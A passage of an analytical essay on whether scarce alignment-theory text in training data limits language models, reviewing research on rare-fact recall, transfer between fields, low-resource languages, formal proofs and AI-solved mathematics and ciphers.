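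Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, searched 2.1 trillion bytes of training text with software that links each mention of a person, place or thing to an entry in a database. They counted the documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" Not every such document contains the answer. When they read a sample of 300 documents for a set of quiz questions, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

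Accuracy rose with the number of relevant documents in the training data. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were ten such documents and more than 55% when there were ten thousand. People who had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them did best on the questions about rare things, which suggests that those questions are not inherently harder.

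To find out whether the documents caused the difference, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion weights on a large web collection. They then grouped quiz questions by how many relevant documents each had, picked 100 from each group, deleted every document relevant to the chosen questions (about 30% of the collection) and trained a new model on what remained. The new model did much worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. On questions that originally had only a few, both models did about equally badly, because the first model had learned almost nothing from those few documents.

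Accuracy on rare questions improved slowly with model size. For questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents in the training data, it rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of weights. Kandpal and colleagues extended this trend and estimated that BLOOM would need more than 10¹⁸ weights, almost six million times as many as it had, to match people or a strong system trained for the task.

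### Rare facts in current models

That estimate now looks too pessimistic for facts that appear in Wikipedia. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 such facts to distinguish those a model had not stored from those it had stored but could not recall. They tested storage by giving the model the article up to the point where the fact appears and having it supply the rest. They tested recall without the article by asking questions in both directions, for example where Oasis played its first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

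GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 26 to 34% without reasoning first. Reasoning in writing before answering reduced the failures to 11 or 12%. Rarity affected recall much more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-read fifth of articles and 94.5% of those from the least-read fifth. It recalled 84.6% of the stored facts from the most-read articles and 63.3% of those from the least-read.

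Even an obscure Wikipedia article has an advantage, though, because developers value Wikipedia as training data and other sites copy it. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) tested more obscure facts, using 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. In the hardest tier, the best models answered only about 22 to 28% correctly, and some of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses. Reasoning before answering did not help in that tier, which suggests that the models had never stored most of these facts. The scores are low partly because a question was placed in the hardest tier only if six reference models all failed it.

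Li's questions about computer scientists are more informative because citation counts measure rarity independently of the models. A model had to name a researcher's subfield and one real paper, system, institution or co-author. The table shows average scores across 140 models, many of them small.

| Citations of the researcher's work | Researchers | Average recognition |
|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | 36 | 7% |
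| 100–499 | 78 | 16% |
| 500–999 | 47 | 24% |
| 1,000–4,999 | 111 | 38% |
| 5,000–9,999 | 41 | 52% |
| 10,000 or more | 32 | 59% |

Citations explain only about a third of the variation in how well models did with different researchers. Models did much better with researchers whose names are associated with widely used software, because tutorials and blog posts repeat those names. Such repetition may also help models learn alignment theory, since its authors discuss much of it on forums, but it helps more with names and headlines than with details. For well-known places and institutions, models gave the correct name 73% of the time but the correct founding year only 47% of the time. Each detail has to appear often enough for a model to learn it, and few of the thousands of documents that mention a famous bridge include its opening date.

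Li produced the paper, code and questions with AI agents in about four days, and the first version had serious errors. *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* judged 9.4% of the questions ambiguous or wrong, and found that Li's estimates of the closed models' sizes did not hold once the scoring was corrected. Li has since revised both. But every check supported Li's finding that, at a given size, open models released in 2026 recalled rare facts no better than those released in 2023. Larger models do know more. In the revised version, a model with ten times as many weights scores about 16 percentage points higher overall.

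### How many exposures a fact needs

Rare facts on the real web differ from common ones in more than frequency, so some researchers invent facts and control how often each appears. In *Physics of Language Models*, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2024) generated biographies of up to 20 million fictional people, with randomly chosen details such as birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. They trained models from scratch on these biographies alone and calculated how many bits of information each model had stored. They count each encounter with a fact, in any wording, as one exposure, so a single pass through a dataset may include a thousand exposures to the fact that Washington, D.C. is the capital of the United States.

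Models stored about two bits per weight after 1,000 exposures to each fact, almost regardless of their design, and about one bit per weight after 100 exposures. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a similar pattern in models with 30 to 500 million weights, which gained little after about 1,000 passes through the data.

A model needs 1,000 exposures to each fact to use its capacity fully, but it can learn a particular fact from fewer if it has capacity to spare. A large model has ample room for alignment theory. At two bits per weight, a model with 1.6 trillion weights could store 3.2 trillion bits. The estimated 36 million tokens of alignment theory come to about 0.6 billion bits, or 0.02% of that capacity, even at 17 bits per token, which is enough to identify any one of 130,000 possible tokens.

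Other text in the training data makes rare facts harder for a model to store. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful biographies with seven parts junk, the models stored a twentieth as much of the useful information after 100 exposures as they did without the junk, and about three-quarters as much after 1,000. In their survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) explain that every training step adjusts the weights to fit the current text, so a rare fact produces few adjustments, and later text can overwrite them.

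Allen-Zhu and Li reduced the damage from a factor of 20 to a factor of two by putting the same special token in front of every useful biography, much as a web address might mark a page from Wikipedia. Models learned by themselves that text with this label was worth storing. Alignment theory might benefit in the same way if developers keep the web addresses of forum posts in the training data.

### Sources too small to learn from

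A model's knowledge of a source can jump suddenly, rather than rise gradually, as the source's share of the training text grows. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) reported this in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They mixed fictional biographies into ordinary web text and trained models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights. When there were 1.28 million biographies, a model with 410 million weights learned almost nothing about them if they made up 10, 20 or 30% of the text. At 40%, it answered 80% of questions about them correctly.

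Longer training hardly helped below the threshold. When biographies made up 20% of the training data, the accuracy of a model with 70 million weights remained close to zero even after training on each of the 320,000 biographies about 3,000 times.

The explanation is that a model with limited capacity spends it where it reduces prediction errors most. Let M be the number of bits the model can store. On web text, its average error is roughly C + A/M^α, where C, A and α are constants, so one more bit of capacity reduces the error by αA/M^(α+1). One more bit spent on a particular fact reduces the error by f, the frequency with which that fact comes up. A model that minimises its total error should therefore store the fact only if

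f > αA/M^(α+1)

The minimum frequency at which a model learns a fact falls as models grow, so larger models learn rarer facts. Gu and colleagues predicted that this threshold would be inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.28. In their experiments, the exponent was about 1.15.

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on a leading model, but the formula allows a guess. The model with 410 million weights began to learn the biographies when each appeared between 75 and 100 times in 32 billion tokens. DeepSeek's larger V4 model has 1.6 trillion weights, about 3,900 times as many, and its developers trained it on 33 trillion tokens. If the formula holds at that size, the model would begin to learn a biography after between two and eight appearances in all its training data.

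That estimate is probably too optimistic. The largest model in the experiments was more than 200 times smaller than DeepSeek's, and the formula assumes that training continues until the model has stored everything worth storing. A model may fail to store a fact that appears five times, even if the fact is worth storing. Bojie Li's results also suggest a higher number. The best models fail most of the questions in the hardest tier, where the typical researcher has about 325 citations. Even so, the large fractions in these experiments, such as 30%, apply to small models and a very large number of facts, and they don't mean that a leading model learns nothing from a source as small as alignment theory.

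The thresholds also make the test of removing nine-tenths of existing alignment theory before pretraining harder to interpret. If the removal made no difference, the models trained with and without the removed text might both be below the threshold, as with the rare quiz questions that Kandpal and colleagues tested, and ten times as much text could still make a great difference. To find out, a developer would also have to train a model on several copies of the alignment theory corpus.

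Including more of a source can reduce what a model learns from it. When biographies made up 20% of the training data, the model with 410 million weights learned almost nothing from the full set of 1.28 million. Gu and colleagues then removed 44% of the biographies and repeated the rest more often, keeping the share at 20%, and the model learned 40% of the original facts. A developer who can give only a small share of training to alignment theory might do better to repeat a few hundred central papers than to include every post once.

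### A theorem, a lemma and a comment

An invented example illustrates what this predicts. Suppose 400 documents discuss a theorem about when an agent can trust a more capable successor. One post contains a lemma from the theorem's proof, and a reader's idea for weakening an assumption appears only in a comment under that post. The counts below are also invented.

| Item | Where it appears | Statements in the training data |
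|---|---|---|
| The theorem in outline | 400 documents | 600 |
| Its exact conditions | 60 of those documents | 80 |
| The lemma | One post and two copies of it | 3 |
| The reader's idea | One comment | 1, or none if the developer dropped the comments |

A leading model should know the outline of alignment theory. Even BLOOM would probably have correctly answered between a quarter and half of factual questions with this many relevant documents in the training data, and today's leading models are larger and have had far more training.

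The model is less likely to learn the theorem's exact conditions, for the same reason that it is less likely to learn the bridge's opening year. Most of the 400 documents give only the popular version, so the model may confidently repeat that version when someone asks for the theorem. If it has stored the conditions but doesn't recall them, reasoning before answering should help, as it did with the obscure Wikipedia facts.

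The lemma is stated three times, which is within the guessed range of two to eight and well below any number of exposures that has reliably worked in an experiment. If asked to state the lemma, the model would probably give a plausible but wrong version or say that it doesn't know. But unlike a birthday, a lemma can be worked out from the definitions, so a model that is good at mathematics might prove it without having retained anything from the post. The controlled experiments rule this out by using random facts.

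The model almost certainly did not retain the reader's idea. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect it to make up an answer instead. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This is because the share of facts seen once is a good estimate of how much the model has not seen at all, and the model cannot distinguish a true birthday it hasn't seen from a false one. Similarly, if 60% of a field's minor ideas appeared only once, and nothing else in the data hinted at them, the model should be wrong about minor ideas at least about 60% of the time. Someone could still lead the model to the reader's idea through discussion, but the model couldn't say who had it first.

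### Invented references

References to papers that don't exist are the most visible sign of this problem. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of 20 topics in computer science, without a search engine. Of the 100 references, 15 were completely correct, 68 described a real paper with some details wrong, and 17 were invented. Accuracy began to improve once a paper had about 90 citations, and above about 1,200 the model reproduced references almost word for word. It needed fewer citations to learn a paper's title and first author than to learn its journal and page numbers. Few forum posts have 90 academic citations, so models probably often get references to alignment theory wrong, as Demski found.

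*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites rates of invented references from 18 to 95% across other studies, depending on the model and on how researchers asked. The pattern extends beyond references. According to *PhantomBench* (2026), models generally make up more about a concept the rarer it is in their training data, and they treat rare concepts much as they treat ones that don't exist.

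Theory does not fully explain why models invent references. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) argues that the statistics of pretraining do not force a model to make mistakes about facts that appear more than once, as most references do. But this result gives only a minimum, and an actual model may need many more than two exposures, as the experiments with biographies suggest.

How often a model invents references is also becoming a worse measure of what it knows. Kalai and colleagues note that most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so models that guess get higher scores. Developers can discourage guessing in post-training without adding any text on the subject. On the harder questions in Li's test, wrong answers rather than refusals made up 98 to 99% of failures for GPT-4.1, but only 3 to 4% for the small versions of GPT-5. A model that declines to name a paper is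 more honest than one that invents it, but it doesn't know any more about the field. A model that can search the web may give correct references even though it has retained nothing from the papers.

### From recalling facts to doing research

So a model's recall, the lowest of the five levels, depends on how much of its training data covers the subject. But a model won't necessarily do poor research in a field just because the field is rare in that data. Kandpal and colleagues left open whether their result extends beyond factual questions.

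Some evidence suggests that models can get better at reasoning without getting better at recalling rare facts. In Li's comparison, models of a given size made no progress on rare facts, while their scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, rose by about two percentage points a month. Similarly, according to Badhe and colleagues, models can do well on bar exam questions but invent local statutes and obscure cases. Such models would benefit more from being able to look up legal sources than from further legal training.

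Badhe and colleagues cite a study in which open models missed about 60% of rare diseases even when the prompt described the patient's symptoms. The prompt didn't include the link between the symptoms and the disease, which is itself a rare fact, so the result doesn't show that the models reason worse about rare diseases once they have the facts.

Poor recall could still lead to poor research, because a researcher often needs a fact that nobody has asked about. Suppose someone shows a model a new argument that fails because of an objection in an old comment. If the model doesn't recall the objection, it won't search for it, and it will approve the argument. Calderon and colleagues found that models often recognised the right answer among several choices when they couldn't produce it themselves. A model might therefore agree with the objection if someone mentions it, but never raise it. This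 would make models worse at judging arguments even if their reasoning were excellent.

Methods of reasoning could also be too rare to learn. Gu and colleagues took a collection of mathematical web pages and replaced every page that mentioned slopes with examples of how to calculate the slope of a line. Small models showed the same sudden threshold as with biographies. Above it, one model that had seen less than 5% of the possible problems solved 60% of new ones, so it had learned a method rather than just memorized answers. But calculating a slope takes only a few steps, and the experiment removed the other pages that might have taught it, whereas a theorist's methods also appear in mathematics, philosophy and economics. There is evidence that models' reasoning draws on many general documents like these.

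A version of the retraining experiment could test whether rarity affects a model's judgement. A developer could remove all the text on one topic in alignment theory, train a second model without it, and then give both models the same definitions and papers to read. Experts would ask both to assess new arguments on the topic and score the answers without knowing which model wrote them. If the second model did worse even with the papers, rarity would have damaged its judgement as well as its recall. Small models would be a poor choice for this test, since Gu and colleagues warn that what a small model learns from a small source may be a poor guide to what a large one would learn.

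## What models do in other fields with little text

Transfer is improvement in one field from training on text from other fields. People who think no other text can make up for missing alignment theory are claiming that transfer to the subject is weak. Researchers have measured transfer directly for only a few pairs of subjects, but models' performance in other fields with little text gives some idea of where transfer works and fails.

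### Measuring transfer in units of text

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, trained models to predict code in the programming language Python. Some models learned from Python alone. Others first learned from ordinary English text and then went through fine-tuning on Python. For each fine-tuned model, Hernandez and colleagues worked out how much more Python a model of the same size would have needed to do equally well without the English. When Python was scarce, the answer followed a simple formula:

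D_T = k × (D_F)^α × N^β

- D_T is the effective data transferred: the number of extra characters of Python that the model without English would have needed.
- D_F is the number of characters of Python in the fine-tuning data.
- N is the number of weights in the model, leaving out those that encode its vocabulary and the positions of words.
- k, α and β are constants that depend on the two kinds of text. For transfer from English to Python, they are about 19,000, 0.18 and 0.38.

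For a model with 40 million weights and 300,000 characters of Python, about the length of a short novel, (D_F)^α is about 9.7 and N^β is about 774, so D_T is roughly 142 million characters. Pretraining on English therefore helped as much as adding about 475 times the Python the model had. (The curves Hernandez and colleagues measured give a figure nearer 1,000 for this case, so the formula is only a rough fit.) With ten times as much Python, D_T rises to about 215 million characters, but that is only 72 times the Python the model has. General pretraining therefore helps most, relative to a field's own text, when that text is scarce.

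By the formula, ten times as much Python multiplied the effective data by only about 1.5, roughly the same gain as from a model three times as large. If alignment theory relates to general text as Python does to English, ten times as much alignment theory would help, but by much less than a factor of ten.

Alignment theory is probably closer to general English text than Python is, since it is mostly English prose and its neighbouring fields are philosophy and mathematics. When half of the general text was code in other programming languages, the constants changed to k = 210,000 and α = 0.096, and the transferred data was about 1,800 times the size of the same 300,000 characters of Python. When Hernandez and colleagues instead mixed 0.3% Python into the English, pretraining was worth 4.5 times as much Python data as before.

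These results all concern average prediction error. A lemma that appears in one forum post contributes almost nothing to that average, so a model could score very well and still not know the lemma. Hernandez and colleagues also tested only Python, and they weren't sure that other pairs of subjects would follow the same kind of formula. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) proposes measuring the "transfer gap" between any two kinds of text to find out where a shortage of specialised data might hold AI back. Nobody seems to have published such a measurement for alignment theory. A developer could make one fairly inexpensively by fine-tuning models of several sizes on 1%, 10% and all of the volunteers' dataset and seeing how quickly the gains shrink.

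### Facts come from particular documents, methods from many

Average error is also a poor guide to what a model carries over from one text to another. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) tried to trace models' answers back to the training documents that influenced them. They gave two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions each. The reasoning questions were school mathematics: two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points and simple equations.

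Retraining without each document in turn would be impractical for millions of documents, so Ruis and colleagues estimated mathematically how the probability of the model's answer would change if a document counted for slightly more in training. They did this for 5 million pretraining documents, totaling 2.5 billion tokens. To check the method, they removed the documents it ranked highest from a smaller model's fine-tuning data, and accuracy fell more than when they removed documents at random.

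For 55% of the smaller model's factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents. The figure for the larger model was 30%, probably because its questions were more obscure. For reasoning questions, the answer appeared there 7% of the time for the smaller model and never for the larger one, although many of the answers and intermediate steps appeared elsewhere in the 5 million documents. The influential documents for reasoning questions showed how to do that kind of problem. One, for example, was JavaScript code that finds the equation of a line. Documents that helped with one slope problem usually helped with others, while each factual question relied on a different set of documents.

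So a model can learn a method from documents that don't contain the answer, which is the kind of transfer alignment theory would need. But the overlap held only within one type of problem, and documents that influenced slope problems did not generally influence arithmetic. A textbook should therefore help with an argument in alignment theory that uses the textbook's method. It's much less clear which textbook would help decide whether a definition of agency captures what people mean by the word.

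The sample covers only a small part of the pretraining data, so the documents that mattered most for reasoning might lie outside it. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely because the documents they found were clearly relevant. A more serious limitation is that calculating a slope is very easy, and nobody has traced a long philosophical argument in the same way.

### Translating Kalamang from one book

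Kalamang is a recently documented language that models had not been trained on. A model can't learn from English text that the Kalamang word for fish is *sor*, so the language is a clean test of what a model can do without training text. Linguists have published a 500-page grammar, a dictionary of over 3,000 entries and about 3,300 sentences with English translations. The grammar has about 99,000 words and is a couple of hundred times smaller than the estimated corpus of alignment theory.

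In the original experiment, researchers put the grammar in a model's context window and asked it to translate. According to *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (2025), the best score into Kalamang was 45.8 out of 100 on a measure that compares short runs of letters with those in a correct translation. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro later scored 59.1, higher than the person it was compared with. This became a well-known example of a model learning a language from a book.

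Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) questioned whether a model can learn to translate Kalamang from a grammar book in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* The earlier test had only 50 short, easy sentences in each direction, and the person used for the human comparison was not fluent in Kalamang. Aycock and colleagues separated the book's translated examples from its explanations of grammar and gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper model. Their measure of translation quality also takes account of word order.

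| Text in the context window | Score into Kalamang | Score into English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations of grammar | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Whole book and 400 more translated sentences | 43.7 | 46.1 |

The examples make up less than a fifth of the book but provided nearly all of its benefit. In translation into Kalamang, the whole book scored 3.6 points higher than the examples alone, and most of that advantage disappeared when Aycock and colleagues laid out the examples more clearly. Translation quality depended on how many of the words in the test sentences appeared in the supplied text. Later studies found similar results. *Reasoning over Grammar* (2026) describes one in which adding grammar did not improve translation and asking the model to reason step by step made it worse.

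General progress in language models has not made up for the lack of text either. In *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2026), GPT-5.2 scored 12.0 on Kalamang when it had no Kalamang text, hardly better than the much older Gemini 1.5 Flash in the table, though the two tests may differ in detail. With sections of the grammar book in context, it scored 27.8. Other text therefore cannot supply the vocabulary that the missing text would have provided.

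The skill of using unfamiliar text transfers, at least after the right kind of training. Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, gave a model with 4 billion weights dictionary entries, example sentences and grammar passages for various little-known languages, and rewarded it according to an automatic translation score. On five unrelated languages that were not in this training, including Kalamang, its average score rose from 18 to 27 out of 100. Supervised fine-tuning on correct translations lowered the score to 9 because the model overfitted to the training languages.

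Alignment theory lacks an automatic score like the one that made this training possible. A computer can score a translation by comparing it letter by letter with a correct one, which is crude, but a good new argument may not resemble any existing argument. The Kalamang results suggest that a model would learn more from worked arguments than from essays about how to argue, though the analogy is loose because knowing the words matters far more in translation than in alignment theory.

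### New and deliberately odd programming languages

A new programming language resembles alignment theory in that the ideas behind it are old and well documented elsewhere, and only the language itself is new. Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026), in *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, tested four models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, on two such languages, Gleam and MoonBit. In July 2025 the code-sharing site GitHub had 2,900 public projects in Gleam and 400 in MoonBit, compared with 21.5 million in Python. Most of the Gleam and MoonBit projects appeared too late to be in the models' training data.

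On 227 hard problems with automatic tests, the models solved 59 to 89% in Python and Java. They solved 27 to 84% in five less popular languages, the smallest of which, Racket, had about a thousandth as many projects as Python. In Gleam and MoonBit, which have almost no text to train on, they solved 0 to 1%. The models could solve most of these problems in Python, so they failed in Gleam and MoonBit because they couldn't write code in those languages.

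Training on a modest amount of text partly solved the problem. When Giagnorio and colleagues continued the pretraining of open models on code from 2,159 Gleam projects and 262 MoonBit projects, the success rate rose to about 15%. It passed 25% when they also restored the models' ability to follow instructions, which further pretraining tends to damage. Training on a similar language can help too. In *Beyond Language Boundaries* (2025), fine-tuning on Java or Python improved a model's performance in Kotlin, Haskell, Swift and AppleScript, and the researchers recommend choosing the popular language most similar to the rare one.

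Some programming languages have no close relatives because they were designed to be odd. A Brainfuck program uses only eight symbols, a Whitespace program consists of spaces, tabs and line breaks, and a Shakespeare program reads like the script of a play. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 80 problems in each of five such languages. Each model had the language's documentation in its context window. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python.

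| Language | Projects on GitHub with the language's tag | Best score of any model |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% |

The models solved only the easiest quarter of the problems, such as adding two numbers. Three worked examples in the prompt raised scores by less than a percentage point on average. The best result came from letting GPT-5.4 run its Befunge-98 programs, read the error messages and try again up to five times.

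Sharma and Chopra blame the models' poor scores on the shortage of text and on companies having no reason to train on these languages. They reject the explanation that the languages are simply hard, because models win olympiad medals and make mathematical discoveries, which are surely harder. This isn't fully convincing, since someone good at proving theorems may be terrible at writing programs out of eight symbols. The scores also don't follow the amount of text. Brainfuck has over 20 times as many projects as Befunge-98, but the models did worse at it, and they scored zero in Whitespace, which also has more text than Befunge-98. Sharma and Chopra concede that settling the matter would require inventing a language no odder than ordinary ones and having developers include varying amounts of it in training.

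In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the models often wrote valid programs that did the wrong thing. In the other three languages, 70 to 100% of GPT-5.4's first attempts failed before they could run. Its Whitespace programs often contained visible characters, which are normal in every other language but forbidden there. Habits from a large field can therefore cause mistakes in a small one. The same could happen in alignment theory if a model applied ordinary probability theory to an uncalculated digit of π.

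These results come from models of early 2026 and before, and newer ones may do much better. But the results suggest that the ability to check answers automatically is not enough to make up for scarce text. A computer could check every answer in these tests within seconds, yet the models still failed because nobody had used those checks to train them.

### Formal proof in Lean

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. A proof in Lean spells out every step, and a small program called the kernel rejects the whole proof if any step is wrong. The shared library of Lean mathematics is also small compared with the millions of public Python projects, so one might expect models to struggle with Lean as they did with Gleam.

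In August 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal version of its model Astra had solved ten research problems, and published a Lean proof of each. There had been no progress on the main result in each for at least ten years. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, reports that each solution cost less than $2,000 at the prices OpenAI charges for a related model. He also points out that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent money on without solving.

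Two things seem to make up for the shortage of Lean text. Models are trained on a vast amount of ordinary mathematics, so they can often produce an informal proof and then only have to translate it into Lean. Lean's kernel can also reject incorrect proofs automatically, which lets developers train a model on its own successful attempts. Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof with reinforcement learning. Together with the geometry system AlphaGeometry 2, it solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. An earlier geometry system reached olympiad level without learning from any human solutions.

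A program can check every answer in Brainfuck too, so automatic checking can't explain the contrast with Lean. One difference is that AI companies want models that prove theorems and have trained for it. Another is that Lean draws on ordinary mathematics, while Brainfuck programmers must give up nearly every familiar tool. Agent foundations looks more like Lean on both counts. Its theorems use standard mathematics and could be written in Lean once the definitions are settled.

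Lean does not check whether a definition is the right one. According to MINT Research, a digest of AI news, the kernel confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to judge whether the statement matches what its author meant. Suppose a theorist wanted a criterion that no realistic trader could exploit, but wrote a definition so narrow that it excluded every interesting trader. Lean would accept a proof that some market meets this criterion, even though the theorem would be useless.

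### Historical ciphers

In autumn 2026, people used general-purpose models to read dozens of old coded letters. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* quotes Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, as saying that AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September.

The best-documented case is a letter in cipher, written in 1809 to Auguste de Marmont, one of Napoleon's marshals. The engineer Carter Church gave the model GPT-6 Astra one prompt and a blurred scan of the letter from a French army journal. The corpus for this cipher was about 1,300 signs long and used 155 different signs, with several for each common letter. Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon* describes how the model searched the web and found a table by the historian Daniel Tant that gave the meanings of 33 signs. The table's label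 named a General Grammont, perhaps a slip for Marmont, and nobody had linked the table to the letter. Those 33 signs covered about a third of the text. The model then helped to build a program that worked out the rest, including signs that stood for whole French words. Geo News' *Napoleon's secret letter remained unsolved for 217 years* (2026) reports that the model ran for about six hours and Church spent a few evenings on the project.

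Hardly any text in this cipher existed, but there was plenty of writing in French and about Napoleon's campaigns and code-breaking. The decisive step was finding an obscure table and seeing that it might apply. The solution was also easy to check, because a wrong key would almost certainly produce nonsense and Napoleon's letter setting out what the message should contain has survived. Church nevertheless told Live Science that verifying solutions is much harder than generating possible ones.

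Tomokiyo expects some of the remaining ciphers to stay unsolved for years because there is less relevant data. The shortage is of coded text to work from rather than training data, so it doesn't support the data-scarcity explanation. If a coded message is short enough, many keys turn it into sensible French, and no reader could tell which is right, even with more training. A model might likewise fail at alignment theory because the available evidence doesn't settle the questions, but in that case experts should fail too.

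### New mathematics, or old mathematics joined together

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they form 372 families of related results, and a typical result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, which cover roughly one problem in eleven if each family corresponds to about one problem. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists among the results a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science, and an answer to a question about operator algebras that had been open since the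 1940s. Many but not all of the proofs come with a version in Lean.

Some of these problems belong to specialised branches with small literatures, but OpenAI has not broken down the results by the size of each branch's literature. Such a breakdown would be one of the best available tests of the data-scarcity explanation, because the same model attempted all 4,000 problems and mathematicians can check proofs in every branch. If the model solved about equally hard problems at least as often in branches with a few hundred papers as in branches with tens of thousands, small literatures would look like a minor obstacle.

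How the model found its results also matters. If it mostly retrieved published answers, the release would be evidence about search and very little evidence about reasoning with scarce text. Retrieval has played a part in earlier work. Sharma and Chopra cite a January 2026 evaluation in which a system based on Google's Gemini attempted 700 problems listed as open in a database of questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The system found solutions to 13, but eight of these were already in the literature and only five seemed to be new.

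Models may also connect published results that nobody had put together. The essay *it's in the literature* illustrates this with Thomas Royen, a retired statistician from the drug industry, who realised that a few formulas standard in his field would prove the Gaussian correlation inequality. Specialists who had worked on it for years didn't know the formulas and expected the proof to come from difficult geometry. The essay suggests that models do the same on a much larger scale, since they have been trained on the literature of every branch.

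Several AI results in mathematics appear to have relied on existing theory. Epoch AI keeps a list of 50 unsolved problems that professional mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, and AI systems had solved three of them by July 2026. According to MINT Research's summary of Epoch AI's account, the solutions applied known techniques and introduced no new theory. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who maintains the database of Erdős problems, called OpenAI's ten August results "big news" and was impressed by the objects the model had constructed, but added that it had drawn on more than a century of accumulated theory.

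Combining known results is still reasoning, though, because someone has to see that two theorems fit together and then prove the steps in between. Most human mathematics also combines known parts in new ways. One of the August results was a group of a kind mathematicians had been looking for since the question arose in 1999, and nobody had published an example for the model to find. An AI-generated disproof of a conjecture by Erdős, from May 2026, had led to five further papers by August, so other mathematicians were evidently able to build on it.

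Outsiders can't yet say how much of the October release belongs in each category, because OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the 372 families and didn't publish the prompts. The evidence so far suggests that models find many new proofs, mostly by recombining known methods, and have done much less to invent frameworks that other mathematicians adopt. A reader of the Royen essay says the mathematician Daniel Litt held a similar view in February 2026, when he saw little sign of models building theory on their own. That judgement may not hold for long, given how much models achieved between February and October.

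Recombination could be very useful in alignment theory. The field borrows from logic, probability, economics, computer science and philosophy, and few people know all five well. A result about bargaining in an economics journal may answer a question an alignment researcher has posed about agents that can read each other's source code. A model has been trained on both, and it needs only a few pages of alignment theory to identify the question. Inventing a framework is a different task, and we can't infer from models' success at proving theorems with existing definitions whether they could have found the logical induction criterion.

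### What carries over to alignment theory

Other text can substitute for alignment theory when a model has to write proofs. Models have proved hard theorems in a formal language with a small library and on problems that specialists had given up on, and a theorem about logical inductors is no more unusual than these. For recall, however, the Kalamang scores confirm that no other text is a substitute.

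Explaining a result lies between the two. With the paper in its context window, a model can connect the new definitions to mathematics it already knows, as the models in the translation experiments connected new words to English. The failures with Brainfuck and Whitespace show that documentation isn't always enough, but alignment theorists write in ordinary language and mathematics, not in a notation designed to be awkward.

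These cases give the least guidance on judging arguments and finding definitions, the levels that matter most for research, because almost every success was in a field with some way to check answers. Developers used such checks to train the olympiad systems and the translation model that learned to use unfamiliar grammars. Church could trust the deciphered letter because it made sense in French. The cases show that a small literature need not prevent competence, but they leave open whether transfer would be enough without the checks.

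They can't easily show the opposite either. We hear about successes in mathematics and code-breaking partly because anyone can confirm them. If a model had an excellent idea about how agents should reason about themselves, experts might argue about it for years, and it would never appear on a list of solved problems. So a lack of famous successes in philosophy is weaker evidence of failure than a lack of proofs would be in mathematics.

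Checking also saves readers' time. If the model behind the October release had written up all 4,000 attempts, and nobody could tell good proofs from bad without careful study, mathematicians would have had to read about eleven manuscripts to find each significant result. A field as small as alignment theory could not spare many people for that, and they might still disagree about which of the eleven arguments was good.

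## Giving the model the missing text

Developers and users can supply missing text after pretraining in several ways, and how well these work tests the fourth premise. The results also help show what a model lacks. If a model still does badly with the right papers in its prompt, it either lacks something other than knowledge or can't make good use of text that it sees only in the prompt.

### Retrieval

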